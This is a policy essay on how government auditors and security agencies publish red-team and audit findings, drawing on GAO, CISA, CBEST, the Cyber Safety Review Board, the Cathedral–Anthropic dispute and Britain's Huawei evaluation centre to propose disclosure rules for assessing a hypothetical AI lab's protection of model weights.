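In June 2018, for example, GAO gave the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) a restricted report with 195 recommendations on its computer security, 184 of them technical. By August, the CDC had carried out 102 of the technical recommendations. In December, GAO published a version of the report that left out the technical details. The delay gave the CDC time to make repairs, and the public could still see how many technical recommendations remained.

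GAO reaches its own conclusions, but the audited agency decides which of its information is sensitive, so an embarrassed agency could try to remove too much. GAO can object but can't declassify the information itself. Readers are still better protected than if the agency wrote the summary, because independent auditors have read the full report and must put their names to the public version.

If a committee asked GAO to review the Larkmoor test, the public version might begin like this:

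> This is the public version of a report we sent to Congress in May 2027. The agency considered some of that report sensitive, so we have left out technical details of its break-in methods and any intelligence it may hold about attackers. Both versions answer the same questions and use the same methods. We read the agency's test records and interviewed its staff, but we did not test Larkmoor's security ourselves.

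The last sentence is important because people might otherwise take an audit of the agency's work as a second opinion on the lab.

### The 2018 report on weapon systems

GAO can also plan a report for publication from the start. For *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), its auditors studied how vulnerable American weapons were to hackers. They read the military's reports on tests from 2012 to 2017, reviewed its policies, and interviewed testers and other officials, including staff from nine major weapons programmes, but did no hacking themselves.

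The military's testers had found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested, often using simple tools. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. In one case, programme staff had fixed only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. Officials in some programmes nevertheless told GAO that their systems were secure and dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic.

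GAO didn't name the weapons, the nine programmes or the test reports, and it planned a classified briefing for Congress. It warned that each example came from one system and might not apply to others, and that the military could have fixed a weakness since the test. It also explained that testers had limits on their time and methods that a real attacker wouldn't face, so the military did not know the full extent of the problem.

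The report contained unwelcome findings about programmes that Congress was paying for, and details such as the password guessed in nine seconds made them hard to dismiss. Leaving out the systems' names did limited harm to the main conclusion, because nearly every system tested had serious weaknesses. A similar report on five unnamed labs would be much less useful if two had failed, because customers would need to know which two.

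Nobody outside government could check the individual examples in GAO's 2018 report, but GAO followed up in 2021. It reported that the military had made progress, though three of the five weapons contracts GAO examined had no cybersecurity requirements when officials signed them. Congress had already ordered the military to assess its weapons before the 2018 report, so it is hard to say how much of the progress came from publishing the report.

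### When an agency won't show its records

In 2026, agencies withheld information from GAO itself. President Trump had created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in January 2025 and told agency heads to give it full and prompt access to their unclassified systems. GAO set out to check whether the agencies had protected those systems and the personal data in them.

Several agencies didn't give GAO the records it needed to verify DOGE's data safeguards. GAO reviewed six agencies, two of which challenged its authority to investigate, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). GAO couldn't establish how much access DOGE had received or whether DOGE staff had followed the security rules.

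GAO published its report anyway in September. The full title of *DOGE* (2026) says that Congress and the public "lack assurance" that systems and data were protected at multiple agencies. GAO did not present the missing evidence as proof of a breach or as a reason to assume that the systems and data were safe. An agency that couldn't finish testing a lab should use a similar title.

### What auditors could examine in AI

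Inspectors general and the GAO audit the government, so they cannot inspect a private lab just because its models are important. They can already examine much of the government's work with labs and some of the work labs do for the government.

| Subject | Who could audit it | What they could do under current law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The government's test of Larkmoor | The testing agency's inspector general, or GAO | Check the test records, the public statement and compliance with the contract |
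| CAISSI, the AI testing centre | The Commerce Department's inspector general, or GAO | Check how it chooses tests, protects companies' secrets and reports results |
| Systems that Larkmoor runs for an agency | That agency's inspector general | Review their security as part of the agency's own programme |
| Larkmoor's records on a federal contract | GAO, for many larger contracts | Read records related to the contract |
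| Larkmoor's main store of weights, if it has no connection with government work | Neither | Nothing without Larkmoor's consent or a new law |

An audit of CAISSI could be especially useful because critics fear political interference. Auditors could compare the centre's drafts with what it sent to the White House. The Commerce Department's inspector general has begun a related review, announced in April in Commerce OIG's *Fiscal Year 2026 FISMA Compliance Evaluation* (2026). That review covers information security across the whole department, so it may include little about the centre, which receives sensitive material from AI developers.

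Audits of this kind are common elsewhere. Starks (2026) reported in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* that the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that more than three quarters of civilian agencies had missed a deadline in the orders, and that CISA had no power to make them comply. An audit of the Larkmoor test might similarly find that the agency had worked competently but could not force the company to replace its cooling contractor's connection by March 2027.

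GAO would have more trouble getting information from the NSA. Under a 2011 directive, intelligence agencies must cooperate with GAO but can withhold information about core intelligence work. The NSA's own inspector general has better access, though her most useful findings might stay classified.

Even where auditors can ask for a company's records, they usually can't break into its systems to test their security. An inspector general can subpoena documents from private companies when she needs them for an audit of her agency, but that power doesn't let her staff attack a data centre. Congress would have to pass a law requiring assessments if they were to cover every frontier developer, including those that refuse government work. It could then let a technical agency do the testing and have GAO check that the agency had treated each lab alike. GAO would need access to the raw results, since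 otherwise it could audit only the agency's description of them.

### Dismissals of inspectors general

An inspector general can publish bad news about her own agency only if she can keep her job afterwards. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons that the law requires. In September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that he had broken the law. She declined to reinstate the eight inspectors general who had sued, because he could give proper notice and dismiss them again.

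In February 2025 he also dismissed Paul Martin, the inspector general of the foreign-aid agency USAID. The day before, Martin's office had reported that staff cuts and an aid freeze had made it hard to monitor $8.2 billion in unspent money. The government didn't explain the dismissal, so nobody can prove that the report caused it, but the timing gave other inspectors general a reason to be cautious.

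Inspectors general also face financial pressure. At the start of October 2025, many of their websites went offline because OMB had withheld funds from their council. OMB also has the final say on the security metrics that inspectors general use.

Trump dismissed the inspectors general of the health department and the Small Business Administration in January 2025, but both offices have still given their agencies poor security ratings since then. That is encouraging, but those ratings are routine, career staff or outside firms do much of the work, and a failing grade for a department's computer security rarely embarrasses a president. An audit that found the White House had softened a report on a favoured AI company would be a much harder test of independence. If an inspector general decided not to start such an audit, the public would probably never know.

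GAO is better protected because its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term and only Congress can remove him. But Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, and the president nominates the permanent successor, subject to the Senate's approval. The DOGE review also showed that a secure job doesn't guarantee access to records. A law on lab assessments should therefore require the testing agency to send its raw results to both its inspector general and GAO on a fixed date, before anyone in the White House has a reason to object to them.

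## Publishing red-team findings without naming the organisation

The federal cybersecurity agency CISA runs red-team exercises against federal agencies, and against critical infrastructure organisations that ask for them. It has published detailed accounts of some exercises without naming the targets, just as GAO withheld names in its 2018 report on weapons.

### Three CISA advisories

In February 2023, CISA released an advisory about a large infrastructure organisation, with sites across the United States, that had asked to be tested by a red team (CISA, 2023). Over three months in 2022, the team tried to reach two sensitive business systems chosen by a few employees who knew about the exercise. It tricked other staff into running its software, spread across several sites and took over workstations connected to both systems. The team reached neither system, because one required a second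 proof of identity at login and it ran out of time on the other.

The team then took 13 deliberately noisy actions to see whether anyone would respond. In its summary, CISA says the organisation did not detect the team, "including when the team attempted to trigger a security response". But its table lists a reaction to three of the 13, including a simulated ransomware attack that four employees reported. The summary of even a very detailed account can therefore overstate the result.

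CISA's main lessons were to watch for unusual activity inside the network, limit administrators' privileges and require a second proof of identity. It also praised the organisation for using strong passwords on its service accounts, which software uses to log in.

The July 2024 advisory describes an exercise at a large civilian agency, run under CISA's power to test federal systems without warning or permission. It took about eight months of 2023. In the first five months, the team imitated a hostile state, took full control of the agency's main Windows network and got from there into a partner organisation. Some staff investigated odd activity, but the agency's security centre never worked out what was happening. CISA then told the centre about the intrusion and spent three months helping it to improve.

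CISA's advisory found that the agency's teams didn't talk to each other and that nobody reliably read the security alerts every day. The red team had reported an unpatched server soon after using it to get in, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available fix. The advisory also lists repairs, such as removing over 30% of the service accounts. It notes that ordinary audits rarely test routes between organisations, partly because of legal agreements and questions of ownership. Routes between a lab and its suppliers could be hard to test for the same reasons.

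CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes the third exercise, a test of about three months that an infrastructure organisation had requested. The team got in through a hidden access program apparently left behind after an earlier security test. The team took over the main network and several sensitive systems, but found no route to the network that held the organisation's industrial equipment.

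The organisation's own security staff had already reported the flaw that exposed the server, but its leaders had put off fixing it. CISA concluded that the leaders had misjudged the risk. After CISA reported the flaw, the defenders removed much of the red team's access, and then the organisers asked them to stand down so that the test could continue. The team's results after that show what an intruder could reach if nobody interfered, but they don't measure how well the defenders would have coped.

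CISA published most details of the attacks, including the names of the tools, but left out the organisations' names, the industries of the two infrastructure organisations and what the sensitive systems did. That choice makes sense for its readers, because thousands of organisations could check for the same faults. Attackers learned little, since CISA's teams mostly used well-known techniques. A statement about Larkmoor, the invented developer, has to name the company and, by contrast, leave out the route the attack took.

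CISA drafts these advisories with the organisation it tested, and readers can't see what the organisation asked it to remove. One PDF of the November advisory still has CISA's label limiting it to recipients' own organisations, with a note that it will be published without restriction, so some people probably read it before the public did.

### Yearly totals and six cancelled services

CISA also publishes a yearly analysis of its risk and vulnerability assessments, which are shorter penetration tests. The analysis for fiscal year 2023 covers 143 assessments, up from 121 the year before, and shows which techniques worked most often. The most common way in was to log in with a valid account, such as one a former employee had left behind.

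These totals are better evidence of common weaknesses than three hand-picked cases. But most of the organisations volunteered, and a different group volunteers each year. If a technique works less often than the year before, defences may have improved, or CISA may have tested better-run organisations. Readers also can't use the totals to judge any one of the 143 organisations.

In September 2026 CISA cut back a different set of services. Geller (2026), in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*, reported that its regional staff would stop performing six kinds of free assessment, covering general resilience, basic resilience measures, ransomware readiness, incident management, dependence on suppliers, and security controls. CISA said it was reducing redundancy, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *CISA Scraps 6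 Free Cybersecurity Assessments for Critical Infrastructure Operators*. The agency now directs organisations to its published performance goals.

The head of an industry coalition told Geller that "severe budget cuts" had forced the decision. CISA has lost about a third of its workforce under President Trump, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). *CISA, Market Failures, and the End of Free Cyber Assessments* (Healey, 2026) argues that something better must replace the assessments.

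It is hard to say how much protection the country lost. *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026) quotes Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs, who regretted the cuts but pointed out that no public data shows how many operators used the assessments or what difference they made. If CISA had published yearly totals for these six services too, its critics would have had a stronger case for keeping them.

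None of the six was a break-in test. A presentation of CISA's free services lists penetration tests separately, so the September decision does not end them. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* that CISA has begun a year-long review of its services, so more cuts could follow. If the advisories stopped, outsiders wouldn't know whether CISA had stopped testing or only stopped publishing.

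### Shared lessons in Britain, a named review in America

The Bank of England has run a scheme called CBEST since 2014 to test the defences of important banks and other financial firms. A firm hires one accredited company to study who might attack it and another to imitate those attackers on its live systems. Regulators follow the test, see the results and agree a repair plan with the firm. The public gets only a periodic summary that names no firm and describes common weaknesses, such as unpatched systems, poor password practices and slow detection.

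CBEST can still give customers some reassurance, because the Bank knows which firm did badly and has legal powers over it. Someone who trusts the Bank's supervision doesn't need to see each result. No American agency supervises AI developers in this way. If an agency tested five labs and published only the shared lessons, customers would have to trust the labs to fix problems that nobody could force them to fix.

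The Cyber Safety Review Board, an American body, did name companies. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021 to investigate major cyber incidents, and its members came from government and the security industry. In April 2024 it published a report on a 2023 breach at Microsoft. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login credentials and read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate.

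The board also got Microsoft to correct the public record. The company had published a likely explanation of how the hackers got the key without direct evidence, and it amended that account in March 2024 after the board had repeatedly asked about it. The report probably changed decisions as well. Microsoft's chief executive told staff in May to put security ahead of other priorities, and its president accepted responsibility before Congress in June for every problem the board had identified. An anonymous advisory could hardly have had these effects, because nobody would have known whom to question.

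But the board had an advantage that an agency testing a lab would lack. The breach was already public, so naming Microsoft revealed little, whereas the public wouldn't know about Larkmoor's failure until someone announced it. The board also had weaknesses, since it couldn't compel companies to give evidence and some of its members worked for Microsoft's competitors.

The board was also easy to shut down. On 20 January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this one. The board was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies, and it never finished. A body that publishes unwelcome findings about named companies needs members whom a new administration can't easily dismiss.

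| Publication | Who can identify the organisation | What a customer learns about one company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CISA's advisories | CISA and the organisation | Nothing, unless she guesses the name |
| CISA's yearly totals | CISA and each organisation, for its own test | Nothing |
| CBEST summaries | The regulators and the firm | Nothing directly, but a regulator can demand repairs |
| The board's report on Microsoft | Everyone | What went wrong and who was responsible |

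### Why anonymity is weak for frontier developers

Anonymous publication spreads lessons and is good evidence that testing happens, since an agency would struggle to invent months of technical detail. But it doesn't assure a customer about the company that holds her data, because she can't tell whether that company failed, passed or was never tested.

Anonymity also depends on there being many candidates. Suppose that an advisory includes a detail that is true of one organisation in ten, such as a recent change of security chief. Among 5,000 hospitals, about 500 would fit. If the advisory had three such details, and they were independent of one another, about five hospitals would still fit besides the right one. Now suppose that the advisory concerns one of five AI labs. The chance that a single such detail fits none of the other four is:

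0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

So one unremarkable detail would identify the lab about two times in three. CISA's advisories contain much rarer details. In its February 2023 advisory, CISA mentions that the test covered more than three million internet addresses, and few organisations have that many. If other labs announced that they had passed, there would be even fewer candidates.

An agency could remove details until nobody could identify the lab, but the remaining finding, something like "a frontier developer had weak access controls", would be too vague to help an engineer. Customers of all five labs would also have reason to worry, and the resulting pressure would be spread across the five instead of falling on the lab that failed.

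A better plan is to publish two documents. The named statement on Larkmoor gives the result, as the company agreed before the test. Later, when several labs and cloud companies have completed similar exercises and made repairs, the agency can publish combined lessons without names. One lesson might be to search for copies of model weights that researchers have made for experiments, and to protect each copy as strictly as the original. Larkmoor's rivals could act on that the same day, and a thief would learn little from it.

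### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, a security firm's attack on the frontier developer Anthropic became public, with Anthropic named and no agreed statement. The firm, Cathedral, sells AI security tools to companies and the government. Its founders are former members of DOGE, the government-efficiency body whose access to federal data GAO had investigated. Cathedral was testing Anthropic under the lab's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to find and report flaws under set rules. The Washington Post then obtained a draft of Cathedral's report.

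According to the draft, Cathedral's AI agents found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, through flaws in business software that other companies also use. They reached meeting records, details of salaries and job offers, and messages in which staff discussed advanced AI models. Cathedral called this a wake-up call for American companies, because weaknesses in ordinary office software could endanger even the most advanced organisations. It said it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

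Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said that Cathedral had reached a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records, but no model weights, AI system code or customers' conversations with its models. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the programme's rules and not fully disclosing what it had done. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Post's article, includes both accounts.

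The two accounts overlap more than they appear to in the argument. Anthropic said that Cathedral first spent days failing to break into the lab's own software. If so, the 12 hours may cover only the approach that worked, and a reader estimating how long a thief would need should add the failed days. Under an agreement like Larkmoor's, the two sides would have fixed the dates and the list of systems in advance.

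The headlines also varied in how they described the target. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) named the whole company, while *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) specified the business systems. For anyone worried about stolen weights, that is the most important distinction in the story. The staff messages could matter as well, but press accounts don't show how technical they were.

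Cathedral and Anthropic both had something to gain. Cathedral has raised $160 million, and an official said three federal agencies had recently hired it, so a dramatic finding is good advertising. Anthropic wants customers to trust it and was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, read the report at the Post's invitation and was the nearest thing to a neutral judge. According to 凤凰网, he thought the researchers had found a significant problem and Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, though he said many companies struggle with this. His opinion supports Cathedral on the main technical point, but settling whether Cathedral broke the rules would require someone with access to both sides' records.

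Others drew conclusions without waiting for that. According to Tangermann, an unnamed Trump administration official told the Post that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. The worry is reasonable, but what Cathedral reached is poor evidence of how hard it would be to steal the weights.

The publicity did some good, since customers learned of a real weakness that Anthropic might not have announced. A neutral examiner could have told them more in three sentences, if the records supported them: "The testers entered some of Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. They did not reach its model weights. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before the testers reported it."

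## A permanent evaluation centre with public reports: Huawei in Britain

Outsiders could not settle the argument between Cathedral and Anthropic because no neutral examiner was already working inside Anthropic. Britain arranged for such examiners at Huawei, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that had become a major supplier to British phone and broadband networks. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Its staff searched Huawei's equipment for weaknesses, and a separate board published yearly reports on their work from 2015 to 2021.

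### Who ran the centre

Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the staff's main duty was to meet the requirements of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later took over this role. Staff had to pass Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services hold, so GCHQ could discuss secrets with the people reading Huawei's source code. The centre's first director had worked at GCHQ for 40 years, and a GCHQ official chaired the panel that chose the second, as described in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015).

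The government created that Board in early 2014, after a parliamentary committee had asked for stronger oversight. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, with a Huawei executive as his deputy. The other members came from government departments, Huawei, and two of its customers, BT and Vodafone. The Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could decide if members disagreed.

The Board's members, including those from Huawei, unanimously agreed on the 2015 report and those from 2018 to 2021. They also decided that none of these reports needed a confidential annex, so there was no secret version of the Board's analysis. The centre's technical findings stayed private. From 2012 it normally sent each finding to GCHQ, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time.

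### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

The Board first offered "only limited assurance" in its *Annual Report 2018*. It repeated the phrase in its 2019 and 2020 reports, then dropped it from the 2021 report.

| Report | Main conclusion | Progress by Huawei |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | The centre met its obligation to provide assurance that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated" | The wider effort to improve Huawei's engineering is starting to show benefits |
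| 2018 | "Only limited assurance" that all risks have been sufficiently mitigated | Disappointing |
| 2019 | Only limited assurance that all risks can be sufficiently mitigated in the long term | "No material progress" |
| 2020 | The same | Limited |
| 2021 | No overall level of assurance | Good on specific defects, but "no overall improvement" in quality |

Readers could easily misunderstand these conclusions. In 2015 the Board had mostly judged the centre's work, but The Register's *Huawei networking kit gets the green light from Blighty's spooks* (2015) reported that the Board had given Huawei a clean bill of health. In its 2019 report, the Board explained that "limited assurance" referred to whether the centre could keep giving operators the information they needed, not to the current security of British networks. But the report's summary applied the phrase to "all risks to UK national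 security", a much broader claim.

The 2020 report also said that the government's strategy ensured that risks were "adequately managed". Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices* summarised it as finding all perceived risks manageable. A careful reader could reconcile this with limited assurance, because operators may be able to cope with bad equipment today but not for another ten years. The Board could have prevented much of the confusion by giving separate conclusions for the present and the long term.

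The change in 2021 is harder to interpret because the Board did not say whether its own level of assurance had changed. The NCSC expected to give better assurance if a new telecoms security law worked as intended. Assessors should tell readers why they have dropped a rating.

### What the engineers found

The centre inspected source code, which programmers write and other software then builds into the program that a machine runs. It therefore also had to confirm that the code it inspected produced the programs running in British networks. It first tried in 2011 and couldn't, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only part of the code.

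Huawei had supplied the full code by December 2017. By the 2018 report, engineers could reliably rebuild only one of four pilot products, and a year later no operator had been able to install that version. The centre found build machines that still held remnants of earlier builds, and tools that their makers no longer supported. It had verified eight product builds by the end of 2019, but each still took special effort outside Huawei's normal process.

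The 2015 report did not mention the failed attempt. In it, the Board told the public that risks had been sufficiently mitigated, four years after the centre first failed to confirm that it was inspecting the right code. The later reports deserve more trust than this one.

Huawei also kept poor track of old software. In one version of its 4G base station, the centre found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts network traffic, and 304 partial copies. A later version improved on this, with six full copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

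Many circuit boards ran an old operating system that was due to lose its maker's mainstream support in 2020. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards by the end of 2019, and they dealt with another 35% during 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their own supported life, which left 25% to repair. Engineers had therefore fixed 52% of the boards, though a reader who saw only the 25% figure might think they had fixed three quarters. The Board didn't explain whether operators had switched off the 23% that had reached the end of their supported life.

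The centre also counted how often the base station's software called unsafe functions for handling memory, which can let an attacker's data overwrite parts of a program. On one circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted sources, about 1,200 of 9,600 calls used unsafe functions, which Huawei's own rules prohibited. Some of the source code gave an unsafe function the name of a safe one, and the NCSC suspected that developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. The misleading names did not affect the count because the centre had counted the calls in the finished program.

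In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators, and in 2019 it reported significantly more. The NCSC attributed the rise to the centre's growing skill and to a few especially bad components, so the totals are weak evidence of whether Huawei's products were getting worse. The most serious case in 2019 involved critical flaws in equipment for fixed-line networks. Huawei patched them on time, but its fix added a command that could turn off other protections.

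### Publishing defects without a guide to using them

The Board named the base station and the OpenSSL library, gave its counts, and listed general types of flaw, such as default passwords. It didn't reveal where in the code the flaws were, how to exploit them or which operators had them. It described the old operating system only as well known and widely used. The government also declined to tell Parliament which equipment the centre had evaluated, saying this was commercially sensitive (Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Cabinet Office*).

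The centre gave operators the details of flaws before the public knew anything, so they could start protecting themselves. If a flaw could affect the whole country, the centre might withhold full details from Huawei until British operators had dealt with the danger, as it did in 2019.

An attacker still learned something from the reports, such as which library was worth examining, but a capable intelligence service could probably have obtained a base station and found that out for itself. The Board argued that it needed the detail to justify lowering its assurance and to warn operators that had no seat on the Board. That seems right, because any software engineer can see that 70 copies of one library is a problem, while a bare statement of "limited assurance" would have left outsiders to guess whether the NCSC had found bad engineering or was responding to politics.

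### What Ernst & Young checked

Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre to check whether Huawei's headquarters could improperly influence it. The British government paid for the audit, and Huawei's deputy chair had to agree to the choice of auditor. Vetted staff from the firm examined the centre's budget, hiring, purchasing, choice of products to test, and reporting, as well as Huawei's cooperation with the centre.

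The auditors never found a major problem, but some of their minor findings are useful to anyone designing a similar centre.

- In the first audit, they found that Huawei's British management had been setting staff bonuses and telling the centre's managers only afterwards.
- In the audit for 2019, they found that three reports on low-impact flaws had reached Huawei before the NCSC or the operators. The centre changed its system to prevent this.
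- In the audit for 2020, they found that Huawei had delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late. They also found that the letter giving the centre's director his independent powers had lapsed on 20 December.

The audit did not cover the technical quality of the centre's work or whether the whole arrangement made sense. The NCSC reviewed the centre's technical competence and repeatedly called its expertise world-class. But the NCSC also directed the centre's work, and its chief executive chaired the Board, so it was partly assessing itself.

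The auditors' four findings for 2020 also omitted the most worrying event of that year. The Board itself disclosed that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined, but it gave no details. An audit of procedures can miss this kind of pressure, because the paperwork may all be in order while the company negotiates over what the examiners will see.

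### Whether the reports did any good

The government argued that Britain knew more about Huawei and its risks than any other country did, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*. The NCSC said it could give even limited assurance only because the centre's staff understood the defects so well. The centre had also shown that it could criticise Huawei, which paid for it. Huawei accepted the criticism in 2018 and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering.

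However, the improvements were slow and narrow. GCHQ first demanded in 2010 that Huawei properly control its software versions. The centre reported these failings in 2016, but Huawei rejected the report, and the centre found the same failings again in 2018. A year after the $2 billion promise, the NCSC had still not seen a credible plan for spending the money. Huawei usually fixed the specific faults examiners pointed out, but the NCSC saw no sign that the company had changed the practices that produced them.

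The Board also had no power over what operators bought. One operator installed a Huawei text-messaging system despite problems the Board had already reported, expecting to upgrade to a version the centre could evaluate. By the 2018 report, it had not upgraded.

In 2019 the NCSC called the discovery of so many defects a sign that the model was "working properly". This is partly fair, since examiners are supposed to find defects, but in 2015 the Board had also treated much more reassuring findings as a success. If good and bad findings both count in a programme's favour, its supporters need another measure, such as how many serious faults the company has failed to fix since the last report.

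The examiners were arguably also answering a different question from that of Huawei's critics, including American officials, who feared that the Chinese state could make use of the company. In 2019 and 2020 the NCSC said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects the centre had found. That finding was probably unwelcome to people who wanted a ban, and it makes the reports more credible. But it applied only to those defects. As long as the centre couldn't match the code it read to the programs in use, it couldn't rule out a hidden change, and no inspection could establish what the Chinese government might order Huawei to do later.

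The reports did not lead to the ban either. In January 2020, ten months after the very critical 2019 report, the government still let operators use Huawei equipment within limits, on condition that the centre's work continued. In May the United States tightened its export rules on foreign-made products that depend on American technology, which threatened Huawei's supply of chips. On 14 July Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by 2027. The Board had no input into either British decision.

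Assurance did matter to the July decision in another way. The NCSC was concerned that the American rules would make Huawei redesign some products with unfamiliar parts, and that neither it nor the centre could then give sufficient assurance about them. The centre gave officials a way to tell when they could no longer vouch for the equipment. But they would probably have reached that conclusion without publishing anything, so the public reports do poorly on the test of changing decisions.

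### How the reports stopped

American sanctions on Huawei also affected the centre, which was part of Huawei's British company. It was added to an American trade blacklist in 2019 and had trouble buying testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei moved it into a new subsidiary that was not on the list. Verdict reported that, after the ban, a minister told Parliament the government was exploring how the centre could keep getting the equipment it needed.

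The June 2021 report appears to be the last one the government published. About two years later, City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* relayed a Telegraph story that Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary, had decided to shelve the next one. Work was continuing in Banbury, but it was unclear whether anyone was still writing reports. In June 2024 the government confirmed that the Board's work had ended and that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. No public announcement seems to settle whether the centre itself still operates.

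The Board's terms of reference had made this easy, because they gave the public no right to read its reports. They required a yearly report to the national security adviser, who could decide how to distribute it. Britain therefore lost its regular public account of Huawei's engineering while operators were still using the equipment.

### A centre at Larkmoor

Larkmoor could pay for a similar centre, where vetted examiners would work full time under an agency's direction. They could look for stray copies of the model weights every week, whereas the government team had only about six weeks to break in. They could also read intelligence about attackers and then examine the systems those attackers would target. Larkmoor could have a seat on the oversight board without compromising the reports, provided that the agency has the final decision, as GCHQ did.

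HCSEC had 39 staff at the end of 2020, and it struggled to recruit people who had the skills and could pass vetting, which typically took six months. Centres of that size for five AI labs would need 195 staff. The entire $10 million budget of the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre would provide about $51,000 for each of them, with nothing left for equipment. This is a strong practical argument for making the labs pay, even though that creates a conflict of interest.

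The politics would be harder than in Britain. Huawei was a foreign supplier that needed permission to stay in the market, so it had a good reason to cooperate, and British ministers had little to lose if a report embarrassed it. Larkmoor is a domestic company whose models its own government may use and promote, and it can sell them without letting evaluators in. Congress would have to give it a reason to accept the centre, for example by making federal contracts depend on it. Repairs would be easier to secure, because Congress can compel a domestic company to make them, whereas Britain relied heavily on Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen.

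The technical work would also differ. Huawei shipped products that the centre could set up in its own building and examine over months, though examiners still had to study five versions of one 5G base station because operators received different software. Larkmoor's defences are a live system that its engineers may change several times a day, and a researcher could copy the weights an hour after the examiners leave. The NCSC aimed to test each relevant Huawei product at least every two years, which would be much too infrequent for Larkmoor.

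Examiners at Larkmoor would also need an equivalent of the check that HCSEC could not do in 2011. If they read only the company's inventory, they might approve one that omits a second copy of the weights. They should search the servers themselves and compare what they find with the inventory.

They would have to publish less about open weaknesses than the Board did, because a thief can't buy a copy of Larkmoor's internal network to study. But they could publish counts once the company had made repairs. With invented numbers, a yearly report might include this:

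> In March 2028 we found 23 copies of Larkmoor's model weights, down from 41 a year earlier. Two were outside the main store, and one of those was not listed in Larkmoor's inventory. Larkmoor has deleted both. We also found an unlisted copy last year.

The last sentence would matter most to a legislator, because it shows that Larkmoor fixed a fault without fixing its cause. Huawei's examiners reported that pattern for years, but no predetermined consequence followed. A law creating centres for AI developers could set one. For example, if examiners found the same kind of serious fault in two consecutive years, agencies could sign no new contracts with the company until a later inspection found no such fault. The law should also set a publication date, so that a minister could not legally shelve the report.

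## Security agreements and outside monitors

Huawei accepted examiners in Banbury because it wanted to keep selling equipment in Britain. American officials have similar leverage over a company when a foreign investor wants to buy into it or when it needs a telecoms licence. They can require the company to sign a security agreement as a condition of approval. They then check that the company complies, sometimes through an outside firm known as a third-party monitor.

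### What the agreements require

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. The Treasury chairs it, and its members include the defence, justice and commerce departments. The committee can negotiate or impose security terms, or ask the president to block an investment if no terms would make it safe.

Many of the terms that CFIUS adopted in 2025 would suit an AI lab. Companies had to separate computer networks, control who could use sensitive systems, and get the government's agreement before moving stored data. Some had to appoint a government-approved security officer or board member. To check compliance, agencies can read the company's regular reports, order outside audits, inspect its premises, and talk to its monitor and security staff. The company may also have to report its own suspected violations.

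Team Telecom is the informal name of a committee led by the attorney general, with the secretaries of defence and homeland security. It advises the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) on applicants with foreign owners or links, and the FCC can make a licence conditional on an agreement with the committee's members. In December 2021, for example, Google and Meta signed agreements for an undersea cable across the Pacific. They promised to assess the risk to sensitive data every year and to be able to stop traffic within 24 hours.

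The public can see much more of Team Telecom's agreements than of CFIUS's. By law, CFIUS must keep confidential what companies tell it, including the fact that they asked for a review. It sends Congress an annual report and then publishes an unclassified version without company names, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026).

| What an outsider might want to know | CFIUS | Team Telecom |
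| --- | --- | --- |
| Which companies have agreements | Only if the company or the government discloses it | Often, from the FCC's licensing files |
| What a company promised | Rarely; the annual report lists types of promise | Often the full text |
| What monitors and auditors found | No | Usually no |
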